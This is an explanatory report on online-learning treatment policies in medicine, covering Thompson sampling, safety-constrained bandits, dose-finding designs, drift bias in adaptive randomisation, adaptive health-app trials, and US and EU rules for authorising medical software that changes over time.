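A policy that learns while treating patients must sometimes try a treatment that may turn out to be worse, because developers can only measure a treatment's effect by giving it to someone. This lets them observe what happens after the policy's own choices. Assigning treatments at random also avoids the confounding found in hospital records. The safety limits must cover the experimentation as well as the final policy, and findings from early patients may not hold for later ones.

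### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, one of the oldest methods for learning in this way, gives each treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. William Thompson proposed it in 1933, according to *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019).

Suppose a hospital compares treatments A and B, and each patient either recovers or doesn't. The software starts by treating every recovery rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Ten patients then receive each treatment, and 6 recover on A and 4 on B. The updated distributions for the two recovery rates are

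$$p_A \sim \text{Beta}(7,5), \qquad p_B \sim \text{Beta}(5,7),$$

where the first number is one plus the recoveries and the second is one plus the failures. For the next patient, the software draws one random rate from each distribution and gives the treatment with the higher draw. A's draw is higher 80% of the time, so the patient has an 80% chance of receiving A. The software adds the patient's outcome to the record and repeats the process. In a contextual bandit, a regression model takes the place of the two rates, so the probabilities also depend on the patient's state.

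As evidence accumulates, the method assigns fewer patients to the treatment that appears worse. If 60 of 100 patients had recovered on A and 40 of 100 on B, the next patient would have about a 99.8% chance of receiving A.

That is efficient as long as patients stay the same. But suppose a response shift cuts A's recovery rate from 60% to 30%, while B's stays at 40%. Another 200 patients would have to receive A before its overall recovery rate fell to 40%. Until then, almost everyone would get the treatment that is now worse. Developers can give less weight to data from earlier patients, which speeds up the correction but makes the estimates noisier when nothing has changed.

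### Limits on experimenting

A minimum randomisation probability keeps the software from dropping a treatment altogether. With a minimum of 10%, B would go to 50 of the next 500 patients instead of one, so a change in its relative merit would show up much sooner. If A remains 20 percentage points better, there will be two fewer recoveries per 100 patients. The minimum also makes other policies easier to evaluate later, because the importance weight for a single decision cannot exceed 10.

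It does nothing to prevent harm, however, and it requires the software to keep giving a treatment that looks worse. It therefore suits only treatments that doctors would be willing to give that patient anyway, and developers have to remove dangerous options before randomisation starts.

Conservative bandits limit the total cost of experimenting. They require that, with high probability, the expected number of successes never falls more than a chosen fraction $\alpha$ below what standard care would have produced:

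$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mu_{a_t} \ge (1-\alpha)\,n\,\mu_0 \quad \text{for every } n,$$

where $\mu_{a_t}$ is the success rate of the treatment given to patient $t$ and $\mu_0$ is that of standard care. Suppose standard care succeeds in 80% of patients and $\alpha$ is 5%. If nothing is known about a new treatment, the software must allow for a success rate of zero, so it has to treat 19 patients with standard care before it can try the new treatment once. Once the data show that the new treatment succeeds at least 60% of the time, four patients on standard care are enough to pay for each trial.

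This limit applies to the average, so, as described earlier, the software could meet it while concentrating all the losses in one group of patients. The calculation also assumes a fixed success rate for standard care. If sicker patients start to arrive and the true rate drops, the software will overestimate how much it can experiment without exceeding the limit.

Trials can also stop a treatment early when its results cross a boundary set in advance. An independent committee usually reviews the results, since investigators who know which treatment is ahead may start to choose patients differently. Testing the data five times at the usual 5% level gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Designers can avoid this increase by using stricter boundaries or a sequential test.

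Harm that hasn't yet appeared can't trigger a stopping rule. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, reviewed 65 trials that planned to change patients' chances of receiving each treatment as results came in. The median time needed to observe an outcome was 56 days. With that delay, a trial that enrols ten patients a week would have enrolled about 80 people before the first patient's outcome was known.

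### Warfarin dosing as a bandit problem

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding and too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke. The right dose varies widely between people, and doctors normally find it by adjusting the dose after repeated blood tests. Bandit researchers often simplify the problem to a choice between a low dose (under 3 mg a day), a medium dose (3 to 7 mg) and a high dose (over 7 mg). About a third of patients need the low dose, according to *Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference in Online Decision Making with High-dimensional Covariates* (2024).

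*Online Learning and Decision-Making under Generalized Linear Model with High-Dimensional Data* (2018) replayed the records of about 5,700 patients. For each patient, an algorithm received 93 items of information, including demographic details, diagnoses and genetic results, and chose one of the three doses. The best algorithm needed about 40 patients before it chose the correct dose more often than physicians had. Three others needed about 90, 180 and 220.

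These records are unusually well suited to such a test because they include the dose that eventually worked for each patient. Researchers can therefore mark any choice right or wrong, even one that no doctor made. But physicians did eventually find that dose for the patients in the records, so the software was compared with their first guess, not with the whole course of care. The score is also based on correct choices, not on bleeds or strokes. Giving a high dose to someone who needs a low one is far more dangerous than giving them a medium dose, yet both count as one error.

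The software also gets feedback immediately in the replay, whereas finding a stable dose in a clinic takes weeks. If 50 patients started treatment in that time, the software would choose doses for all of them before it learned anything from the first. No one in the replay received a dose that the software chose, so its choices could not harm the 40 to 220 patients it learned from.

*Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* (2024) calls the need for active exploration a critical limitation of online methods and proposes learning a warfarin policy from past records instead. This avoids experimenting on patients but brings back the problems of offline evaluation.

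### Finding a tolerable dose

Early-phase cancer trials have for decades adjusted doses as results come in, with explicit limits on toxicity. The aim of a phase I trial is to find a suitable dose for later trials, often the highest one whose rate of serious side effects is acceptable. Researchers can't divide patients evenly among the doses, because the highest may be dangerous.

The traditional method, known as 3+3, gives three patients the same dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and if two or more do, the dose is considered too high. The rule is easy to follow but uses only the results from the current dose.

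The continual reassessment method fits a model that links dose to toxicity and updates it as results arrive. The next patients receive the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to a target, such as 30%. Escalation with overdose control also limits the chance that the next dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose, commonly to 25%.

To illustrate the difference, suppose there are four doses, the target is 30%, and the drug is initially equally likely to be mild, moderate or severe. Three patients receive dose 2, and one has a serious side effect. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities in the last column.

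| Drug | Toxicity at dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Probability after three patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| Moderate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 36% |
| Severe | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 41% |

Averaged over the three possibilities, the estimated toxicity is 22% at dose 2 and 36% at dose 3. The continual reassessment method moves up to dose 3, because 36% is closer to the 30% target than 22% is. Overdose control keeps the next patients on dose 2, because there is a 41% chance that the drug is severe, in which case dose 3 would harm half the patients who took it.

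Sometimes a higher dose isn't reliably more toxic, for example when a trial compares combinations of drugs. *An information-theoretic approach for selecting arms in clinical trials* (2017) proposes a limit for such cases. A treatment stays available if the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds 45% is within an allowance. The allowance starts at 100%, so that every treatment can be tried, and falls by 3.5 percentage points per patient, reaching 30% after 20 patients. After ten patients it is still 65%, so a treatment that is more likely than not to be too toxic could remain in use.

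*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) reports that the 3+3 and continual reassessment methods were still the usual choices in practice, and criticises earlier bandit designs for leaving out an explicit safety limit during the trial. *SDF-Bayes* (2021), a design for drug combinations, sets such a limit by requiring that, with high probability, the share of patients in the trial who have a serious side effect does not exceed the target plus a margin.

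With 60 patients, a target of 30% and a margin of 5 points, the limit allows 21 serious side effects. The trial could give 40 patients a combination with 20% toxicity and 20 patients one with 60%, and the expected total would be 20, which is within the limit. The limit controls the total harm in the trial, but it protects individual patients less well than overdose control does.

All these designs use results from earlier patients as evidence about later ones. If doctors enrol fitter patients first and frailer ones once the drug seems safe, the model will underestimate the risk to the frailer patients. A trial of 30 patients is too small to give reliable separate estimates for the two groups.

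### Why drift misleads adaptive allocation

Response-adaptive randomisation applies the same idea to comparing treatments. Later patients have a higher chance of receiving whichever treatment has done better so far, and Thompson sampling is one way to set that chance. The earliest such trial in the review by Wilson and colleagues, from 1985, tested a heart-lung machine in newborns with failing lungs. The procedure assigned 11 of 12 babies to the machine, and all 11 survived. The one baby assigned to usual treatment died. One control patient was too few to settle whether the machine was better than usual treatment. The next such trials in the review date from 2003.

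A less obvious problem is drift, the statisticians' term for changes in patients or care during the trial. Suppose treatments A and B are identical. In the first period, the trial assigns 100 patients to each, and 40% die on either treatment. Background care then improves, and mortality falls to 20%. Because A had a small lead by chance at an interim check, the trial assigns 150 patients to A and 50 to B in the second period.

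| Period | Patients on A | Deaths on A | Patients on B | Deaths on B | Mortality, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40% and 40% |
| Second | 150 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 20% and 20% |
| Both together | 250 | 70 | 150 | 50 | 28% and 33.3% |

A appears to save lives because 60% of its patients arrived in the better period, compared with a third of B's. Comparing patients within each period removes this false difference. Equal allocation throughout would have prevented it, and both treatments would have shown 30% mortality. In a trial of 400 people, chance could easily explain a gap between 28% and 33.3%, but with ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the gap would look highly significant.

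The error can also reinforce itself. If the algorithm uses the combined figures, they will count as further evidence for A, and it will assign even more patients to A. If mortality had instead risen from 20% to 40%, the combined mortality would have been 32% for A and 26.7% for B, and the algorithm would have shifted assignments towards B. A continuously learning policy in routine care can make the same error if it pools data from all its past patients.

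Drift of this kind is common. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) cites a 1987 study by Kalish and Begg, who found moderate changes in overall outcomes over time in large cancer trials. The 2019 paper proposes enrolling patients in blocks and keeping the allocation constant within each block, so that analysts can compare similar groups. Drift within a block then doesn't bias the comparison, because patients on one treatment are as likely as those on the other to have arrived early or late in the block.

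The analysis must also suit the kind of drift. *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) simulated trials with ten treatments that joined at different times and shared one control group. When outcomes improved over time, comparing each treatment with all the controls produced too many false positives. Adjusting for patients' enrollment period kept the error rate under control, whatever the strength or pattern of the trend. Adjusting with a smooth curve over time also worked when the change was gradual, but failed when it was abrupt, as it might be after a new guideline.

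Another option is a randomisation test, which doesn't need a model of the drift. Analysts keep the patients in their original order with their actual outcomes and rerun the allocation procedure thousands of times, as if the treatments were identical. They count how often the reruns produce a difference between treatments as large as the real one. Since every rerun contains the same drift, drift alone can't make the real result look unusual. *Response adaptive designs for binary responses* (2017) discusses this test as a correction for unknown trends of any type.

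These methods deal with drift that affects both treatments equally. If A works in the first period but not in the second, perhaps because a new drug interferes with it, its average effect over the trial may not describe patients in either period. Analysts can compare the periods, but few patients may still be assigned to B in the second.

### The dispute over response-adaptive randomisation

Critics argue that the method gives up statistical power for a modest benefit to patients. In the second period of the example, 200 patients split 150 to 50 provide only as much information about the difference between treatments as 150 patients split evenly. The trial must therefore run longer, which delays the answer for everyone outside it. If the worse treatment is ahead by chance, more patients may be assigned to it. A change in the allocation can also reveal which treatment is ahead.

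Many people think a trial is ethically justified only while doctors are uncertain which treatment is better, a principle known as equipoise. *Considerations raised during the regulatory and ethics review of platform clinical trials* found different interpretations of this principle when allocation is adaptive. If equipoise requires complete uncertainty, a trial that assigns 80% of patients to one treatment no longer meets it, but unequal allocation can be acceptable if equipoise requires only that the question remain unsettled among experts.

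Defenders reply that the criticisms apply mainly to poor designs and to trials with two treatments. With several treatments, moving patients away from those that are doing poorly can strengthen the comparison between the best treatment and a control group whose size is protected. Trials can also begin with fixed allocation and limit how far the allocation shifts afterwards. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, reviewed the long debate, in which papers disagree about how useful the method is.

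Actual trials give defenders some support. Of the 65 trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 88% began with a period of fixed allocation and 51% restricted later changes in allocation. Those with results enrolled 22% fewer patients than planned on average, and none assigned too many patients to an ineffective treatment. But 85% of the trials also planned other adaptations, such as stopping early, which could account for much of the reduction. More than half of those with results reported the changes in allocation inadequately. None of the completed trials accounted for drift, so they did little to address the critics' main objection.

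REMAP-CAP, a trial in intensive care, tests treatments for severe pneumonia. It has enrolled more than 13,000 patients in over 300 hospitals since 2016, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*. It is a platform trial, which can add and drop treatments while it runs. It groups treatments into domains, such as antivirals, and nearly half its patients have been randomised in more than one domain.

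*Operationalisation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 trials* describes how REMAP-CAP activated its pandemic mode when COVID-19 emerged and began testing treatments for it. Wilson and colleagues report that the trial adjusts its analysis for time in 13-week blocks. This should remove most slow drift, but death rates and standard care could change in far less than 13 weeks during a pandemic.

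RECOVERY, a British platform trial for COVID-19, assigned patients to treatments in fixed proportions. *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* simulated adaptive allocation with data resembling the trial's. In the simulations, more patients received dexamethasone, the steroid RECOVERY had shown to reduce deaths, which lowered mortality within the trial. But adaptive allocation could also reduce the chance of detecting an effective treatment. RECOVERY's result changed care worldwide within weeks, so a delay caused by lower statistical power might have led to more deaths outside the trial than adaptive allocation would have prevented within it.

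### Rules for adaptive trials

Drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The ICH draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) covers trials meant to confirm that a treatment works. It allows changes during a trial only if the protocol specified them in advance, and it recommends limiting their number and complexity.

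The draft does not prohibit response-adaptive randomisation, but it describes bias from drift as perhaps the most concerning problem. Anyone proposing the method should explain how likely background care and patients are to change, and how the analysis will control false positives. One approach that ICH suggests is to change the allocation at only one or a few interim analyses and combine the stages with weights fixed in advance. For two stages, the test statistic is

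$$Z = \sqrt{w}\,Z_1 + \sqrt{1-w}\,Z_2,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ compare the treatments within each stage and $w$ is the planned weight of the first. In the earlier example, both comparisons are zero, so $Z$ is zero however many patients the trial moved to A. ICH also mentions randomisation tests but warns that such a design may have less power than one with fixed allocation.

Updating a bandit after every patient is very different from making one or two planned changes. A developer who wants to confirm a policy's benefit would find it easier to let the policy learn in an exploratory trial, lock it, and compare the locked version with usual care.

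ICH endorsed the E20 draft for consultation in June 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reported that drug companies and European industry groups broadly praised it but objected that it seemed to require more justification for adaptive designs than for other designs. E20 is probably still a draft. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) lists only a guideline on good clinical practice as newly final in June 2026. GMP Publishing's *ICH* news page names a drug stability guideline among those adopted in November, but it doesn't give a full list, so it doesn't rule out E20.

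Until ICH adopts a final version, regional guidance remains valid. In the United States, this is FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials of drugs and biologics, which *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* describes as also useful for early-phase trials. Neither the ICH draft nor the FDA guidance authorises software to keep updating itself in routine care, which medical device rules govern.

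### Learning online in health apps

Continuous learning has gone furthest in phone apps, which can randomise people quickly. Zhao points out that the same pace would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

The HeartSteps app could send an activity suggestion at five times each day. In its first trial, which was micro-randomised, the app chose at random each time whether to send one. A suggestion raised step counts in the next half hour by about 14% on average, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06), and the effect faded over the six weeks. People had probably grown used to the messages, a response shift caused by the app itself. A policy that learned only from the first week would have sent too many suggestions in the sixth.

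A later version used Thompson sampling to learn when a suggestion led each person to walk more. Its developers kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 10% and 80%, and the app sent none while the person was driving. They also gave the algorithm an estimate of how much a message sent now can reduce the effect of later ones. This partly makes up for the fact that the bandit does not account for delayed effects.

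Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), it decides twice a day whether to send a prompt, making 140 decisions per person over ten weeks. A toothbrush with sensors measures their brushing. The developers could simulate how people brush using data from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days, but nobody in that study received prompts, so they had to assume how much a prompt would help.

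They first ran the algorithm with ten people in spring 2023. The main trial began that autumn and was designed for about 70, with around five starting every two weeks, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). At that rate, the last participants start about six months after the first. The algorithm, which *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes as a generalised form of Thompson sampling, pooled data across participants because one person's 140 decisions are too few to learn much from. The prompts that later participants received therefore depended on what earlier ones had done. If later participants differed from earlier ones, the pooled data could mislead the algorithm. Pooling also means that analysts can't treat the participants' results as independent.

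The algorithm kept the probability of a prompt between 20% and 80% so that it continued to collect data on both prompting and not prompting. The reward measured brushing, with a deduction for prompts likely to become a burden. Brushing is only a proxy for dental health. If no reading arrives, the person may have skipped brushing, used another toothbrush or lost the connection, so an algorithm that records every missing reading as zero could draw false conclusions about the prompts.

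The trial team also built an automatic system to monitor the algorithm, protect participants and keep the data usable for later analysis. Software failures can do damage without being obvious. If the software can't read yesterday's data, it may base today's decisions on old information, and if it saves the wrong probability for a prompt, analysts can no longer weight that decision correctly. Developers need to choose a fallback for such cases in advance, such as sending prompts with a fixed probability until the data return. Despite the monitoring, an engineering fault caused the data of seven of the 79 people who eventually enrolled to be saved incorrectly, and the researchers had to leave them out of their analysis.

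After the trial, the researchers used resampling to examine how the algorithm had behaved. An algorithm that adjusts its probabilities as it runs will seem to have found the best moments for a prompt even if prompts never work, because chance successes push the probabilities up. The researchers can simulate participants from the trial's data with any effect of the prompts removed, then run the algorithm on them many times. If the same pattern often appears in those runs, the original trial gives little evidence that the algorithm learned when to send prompts.

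## Getting a changing policy authorised

Once hospitals are using an insulin policy, its developer can't freely improve it. In most countries, software that chooses a treatment is a medical device, and regulators authorise a device based on evidence about one version.

### When treatment software counts as a device

US law defines a device mainly by its purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress excluded some software functions from this definition, as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) notes. One exclusion covers certain decision support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or sensor signals, and it must let professionals review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

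A published dosing table turned into an app might qualify. An insulin pump's controller would not, because it acts on a sensor signal with no professional involved. A neural network that recommends vasopressor doses probably wouldn't, since a doctor has no practical way to check how it arrived at a dose.

A device that needs FDA's authorisation can reach the US market by three main routes. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. A 510(k) submission shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for devices that have no predicate but don't need premarket approval. FDA used this route in 2019 to create a category for software that calculates insulin doses from glucose readings and commands a pump. Makers of similar software can now submit a 510(k).

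All three routes suit products that stay the same. FDA generally requires a further submission when a maker changes a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A device with 510(k) clearance needs one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as retraining a dosing policy easily could. A policy that retrained itself every night would need a new submission every day, and each review takes months. Without any review, though, patients would receive doses chosen by a version that nobody outside the company had examined.

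### The predetermined change control plan

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device. The maker describes its planned changes and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new submission. FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify people if the device doesn't work as planned. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials stressed that the law covers every type of device and that a plan is optional. A maker can still submit each change separately.

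FDA proposed predetermined change control plans for AI in its 2019 discussion paper. It published draft guidance in April 2023, finalised it on 4 December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the new version to 18 August and treats the December document as a first step, although it was already final. FDA's summary of the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three-part plan and three routes to market. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

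The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends limiting it to a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify. The maker should state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will implement each update, and whether every customer will get the same version. Changes that may be suitable include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting input from another make of sensor, and improving performance for a particular group within the authorised patient population.

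The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components.

| Component | What FDA asks the maker to set out | What that could mean for an insulin policy |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data will come from, whether they represent the intended patients, and how test data stay hidden from developers | Recent patients from several hospitals, with some hospitals kept only for testing |
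| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining | Retraining once a year or after a detected drift, with the inputs and maximum dose fixed |
| Performance evaluation | Study design, measures, statistical tests and pass marks | Rates of low and high glucose in each patient group |
| Update procedures | How users receive and learn about a new version, and how the maker monitors it | A notice to wards about changed doses, and a way to restore the old version |

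Several of these items address distribution shift. FDA asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data so that performance reflects current patients and the current standard of care, and how the maker will detect a change in performance in a subgroup. The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, because small declines across versions can add up to a large one.

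If a new version fails its test, the maker must generally record the failure and leave the change out. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the maker may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A corrupted file would be a fair reason to repeat a test. But the maker decides, at least at first, whether the cause was unrelated, and it has a strong interest in releasing the update.

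The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. For example, one planned change might let an insulin policy accept a new glucose sensor, and another might retrain it to aim for lower glucose. If the sensor reads 10 mg/dL too high, either change might be safe alone, but together they could lower patients' glucose below 70 mg/dL.

### What falls outside a plan

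A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. It should generally also keep the device within its indications for use, which describe the condition and patients the device is for, although FDA allows a few exceptions, such as naming an additional compatible device. A change that wouldn't have needed a submission anyway doesn't belong in a plan, and the maker just documents it.

A change can also fall outside the plan because the maker didn't follow the protocol. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The maker retrains the software but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The maker therefore needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the change. Releasing a significant change outside the plan can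 make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can then seize it or go to court.

Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too. In some cases, a maker can use a shorter form, the special 510(k), to amend an existing plan, but not to establish one. A competitor that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version that FDA reviewed, not one later changed under the plan. Otherwise, a new device could gain clearance by matching an updated version that FDA had never examined.

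### Updates without a person in between

The guidance covers devices that update themselves, a process FDA calls continuous learning. FDA says it "will consider" plans for such updates and acknowledges that they add complexity. It suggests that makers limit how far the software can change itself and discuss the plan with the agency before applying. It also accepts the idea of local updates, which make one hospital's version differ from another's, if the maker explains in the plan which local conditions justify the difference.

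This leaves a continuously learning insulin policy legally possible but gives its maker little idea what FDA would accept. A boundary might keep every dose within 10% of what the original, tested version would have given in the same state. That is easy to check in software but doesn't guarantee safety, because 10% more insulin could still harm a patient for whom the original dose was already too high. It would also prevent a large correction after a response shift, when the patient might need half the original dose.

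Some personalisation doesn't need this kind of plan. An insulin pump may use a fixed formula to recalculate a person's daily insulin requirement from the past week's data. The maker can test that formula across many patients before authorisation, and FDA can review it as part of the original device. Retraining a neural network on hospital data is harder to review in advance because neither the new data nor the resulting rule exists yet.

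### A worked case for insulin

Suppose FDA has authorised a locked policy that recommends insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes on general wards. A doctor confirms each dose, and the software never recommends more than 10 units at once. The table applies FDA's examples to changes the maker might want to make. FDA would decide each case based on the device's risks and benefits.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Reason |
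|---|---|---|
| Retrain each year on similar patients with the same inputs | Probably | It aims to maintain or improve performance within the same use |
| Accept readings from another glucose sensor | Probably | The plan can state the accuracy the sensor must have |
| Improve doses for ward patients taking steroids | Possibly | They already belong to the authorised population, but the plan must name them and set pass marks |
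| Adjust the policy separately for each hospital | Possibly | The plan must explain which local conditions justify it |
| Let the software retrain itself every night | Uncertain | FDA will consider it, preferably with firm boundaries |
| Raise the maximum dose from 10 to 15 units | Unlikely | It weakens a hard limit on which the original safety case relied |
| Treat children or people with type 1 diabetes | No | They fall outside the authorised population |
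| Give doses without a doctor's confirmation | No | It introduces risks that the original review did not cover |

The steroid case resembles the ventilator example, where FDA accepts retraining for a group that previously had too little data. The sensor case resembles the example of software that analyses skin photographs, which can move to new smartphones if their cameras meet a stated specification. In another example, FDA requires a new submission if the maker of a cancer-imaging system wants to use it with a different dose of the imaging drug sold alongside it. Moving an insulin policy to a faster-acting insulin would raise a similar concern, because the timing the policy learned would no longer be right.

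Even the yearly retraining is difficult, because new versions are hard to test. The maker of software that reads X-rays can run a new version on stored images and compare its answers with known diagnoses. Stored insulin records don't allow that comparison, so testing a version that recommends different doses requires either off-policy evaluation, with the problems described earlier, or new patients.

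In the ventilator example, the maker collects additional clinical data and checks outcomes and adverse events against pass marks set in advance. Such a study may need FDA's permission, known as an investigational device exemption, if it poses a significant risk to patients. Asked about this at the FDA webinar, Aneesh Deoras, an official in the agency's cardiovascular device office, said the answer would depend on the device, but that a change needing an exemption would probably be too significant for a plan.

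If FDA applies that view to insulin, a plan would suit mainly small changes. Suppose a retrained version gives the same dose as the old one in 95% of decisions and differs by one unit in the rest. Clinicians routinely prescribe doses on both sides of such a difference, so the records should contain good evidence about it. A version that doubled some doses after a response shift would need a real study and probably a new submission, so the maker would have less freedom to update the policy after a large shift than after a small one.

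### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used the option. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023, before the guidance was final.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of the public documents for those 43 devices listed the planned changes, 83% described a protocol, 74% explained how the maker would notify users and 72% mentioned an impact assessment. About 31 devices had all four. Among those with a notification plan, 30% relied on direct messages to users and 70% on changes to the labelling or instructions, so a ward that doesn't reread the instructions could miss a change in dosing.

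Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Some makers may not have written a plan because they have no significant changes in mind. Makers can also withhold trade secrets from public summaries, so an item missing from a summary may still have been in the plan FDA reviewed. The counts cover all AI devices and don't show how many of the 43 recommend treatment.

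As of December 2026, the FDA appears not to have authorised any device that retrains itself on new patients during use. The insulin products described earlier that adjust to their users follow rules their makers fixed in advance.

### Devices that act on the body by themselves

Some devices measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically, for example by reading blood pressure and changing the rate of a vasopressor infusion. FDA calls this physiologic closed-loop control, and its 2023 guidance addresses questions about these devices that a PCCP doesn't settle.

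FDA recommends that device makers examine how patients differ and how one patient's response varies over time. They should also plan for a failed sensor, a blocked line or a disturbance such as bleeding. Each device needs a fallback for when automatic control is no longer safe, and staff need enough warning and training to take over. Makers may use simulated patients for much of the testing if they can show that the simulation is credible for that purpose.

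These recommendations suit the problem of changing patients well because they call for testing a range of responses instead of an average patient, much as the robust methods described earlier do. Neither offers assurance for a patient outside the chosen range. If the maker later retrained the controller, it would have to repeat the tests of the whole loop, since changing the software can alter how the pump, sensor and patient behave together.

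### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Language models don't fit these rules easily, because the same question can produce different answers and a supplier may change the underlying model. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. On 18 August, the FDA had issued a discussion paper on such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026). According to the agency's page for the paper, it is not guidance and proposes no change of policy.

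*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts devices along two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving general information to directing an action, acting under supervision, and finally acting alone. The second is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. The language-model sepsis policy described earlier directs an action. It would sit high on the second axis even with a doctor checking it, because a wrong vasopressor dose can kill.

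RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering an evaluation loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify. Standard tests would first assess the software's knowledge and safe behaviour. The software might then run silently alongside real care, or clinicians might review its answers. None of these steps would show what happens to patients who receive the doses a treatment policy recommends.

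The most consequential proposal is that FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them. This looks reasonable for software whose mistakes are easy to see and reverse. It is much riskier for insulin or vasopressor dosing, where monitoring would detect a problem only after patients had been injured.

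RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments had arrived and that their advice differed widely. One disagreement is over who should be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their products. These groups have a good case when an error comes from the model, particularly since physicians in the simulation described earlier missed about one in six extreme doses. But a developer may not know that a hospital has changed its feeding schedule or laboratory equipment, and can't correct for the change if the hospital has no duty to report it.

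Business groups are more concerned about the burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but wants FDA to refine them. It warns that a framework poorly calibrated in either direction could delay useful tools or drive investment away. It also wants FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Lenz raises the more basic difficulty that a maker normally sets pass marks from the product's design requirements, but the paper doesn't explain how to write such requirements for software whose outputs vary.

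Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the top priorities on FDA's list for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027) include draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of the January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life. The agency took comments on the list until 30 November. In October, US and UK regulators were still discussing new frameworks for generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

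### Duties after release

Authorisation brings continuing duties whether or not a device has a plan. A US manufacturer must normally report to FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report malfunctions that could do so if they recurred. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, and FDA can order further surveillance of some higher-risk devices.

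These reports describe individual events, so they can fail to show that an average rate has exceeded its limit. In the hospital example at the start, a change in the mix of patients raised the rate of low glucose from 3% to 5% of patient-days, above the policy's 4% limit. If nearly all the extra episodes were mild, staff would treat each one with juice or glucose tablets and might never file a report.

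European law comes closer to covering this case. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days and sooner for deaths. It also requires them to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and observation period and writes them into its surveillance plan.

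### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation is one of two sets of EU rules that apply to treatment software. Under it, software that informs treatment decisions is a device, and its risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. Closed-loop systems generally fall into the highest class. An independent "notified body" assesses all but the lowest-risk devices, and the manufacturer needs its approval for later changes that could affect safety or performance.

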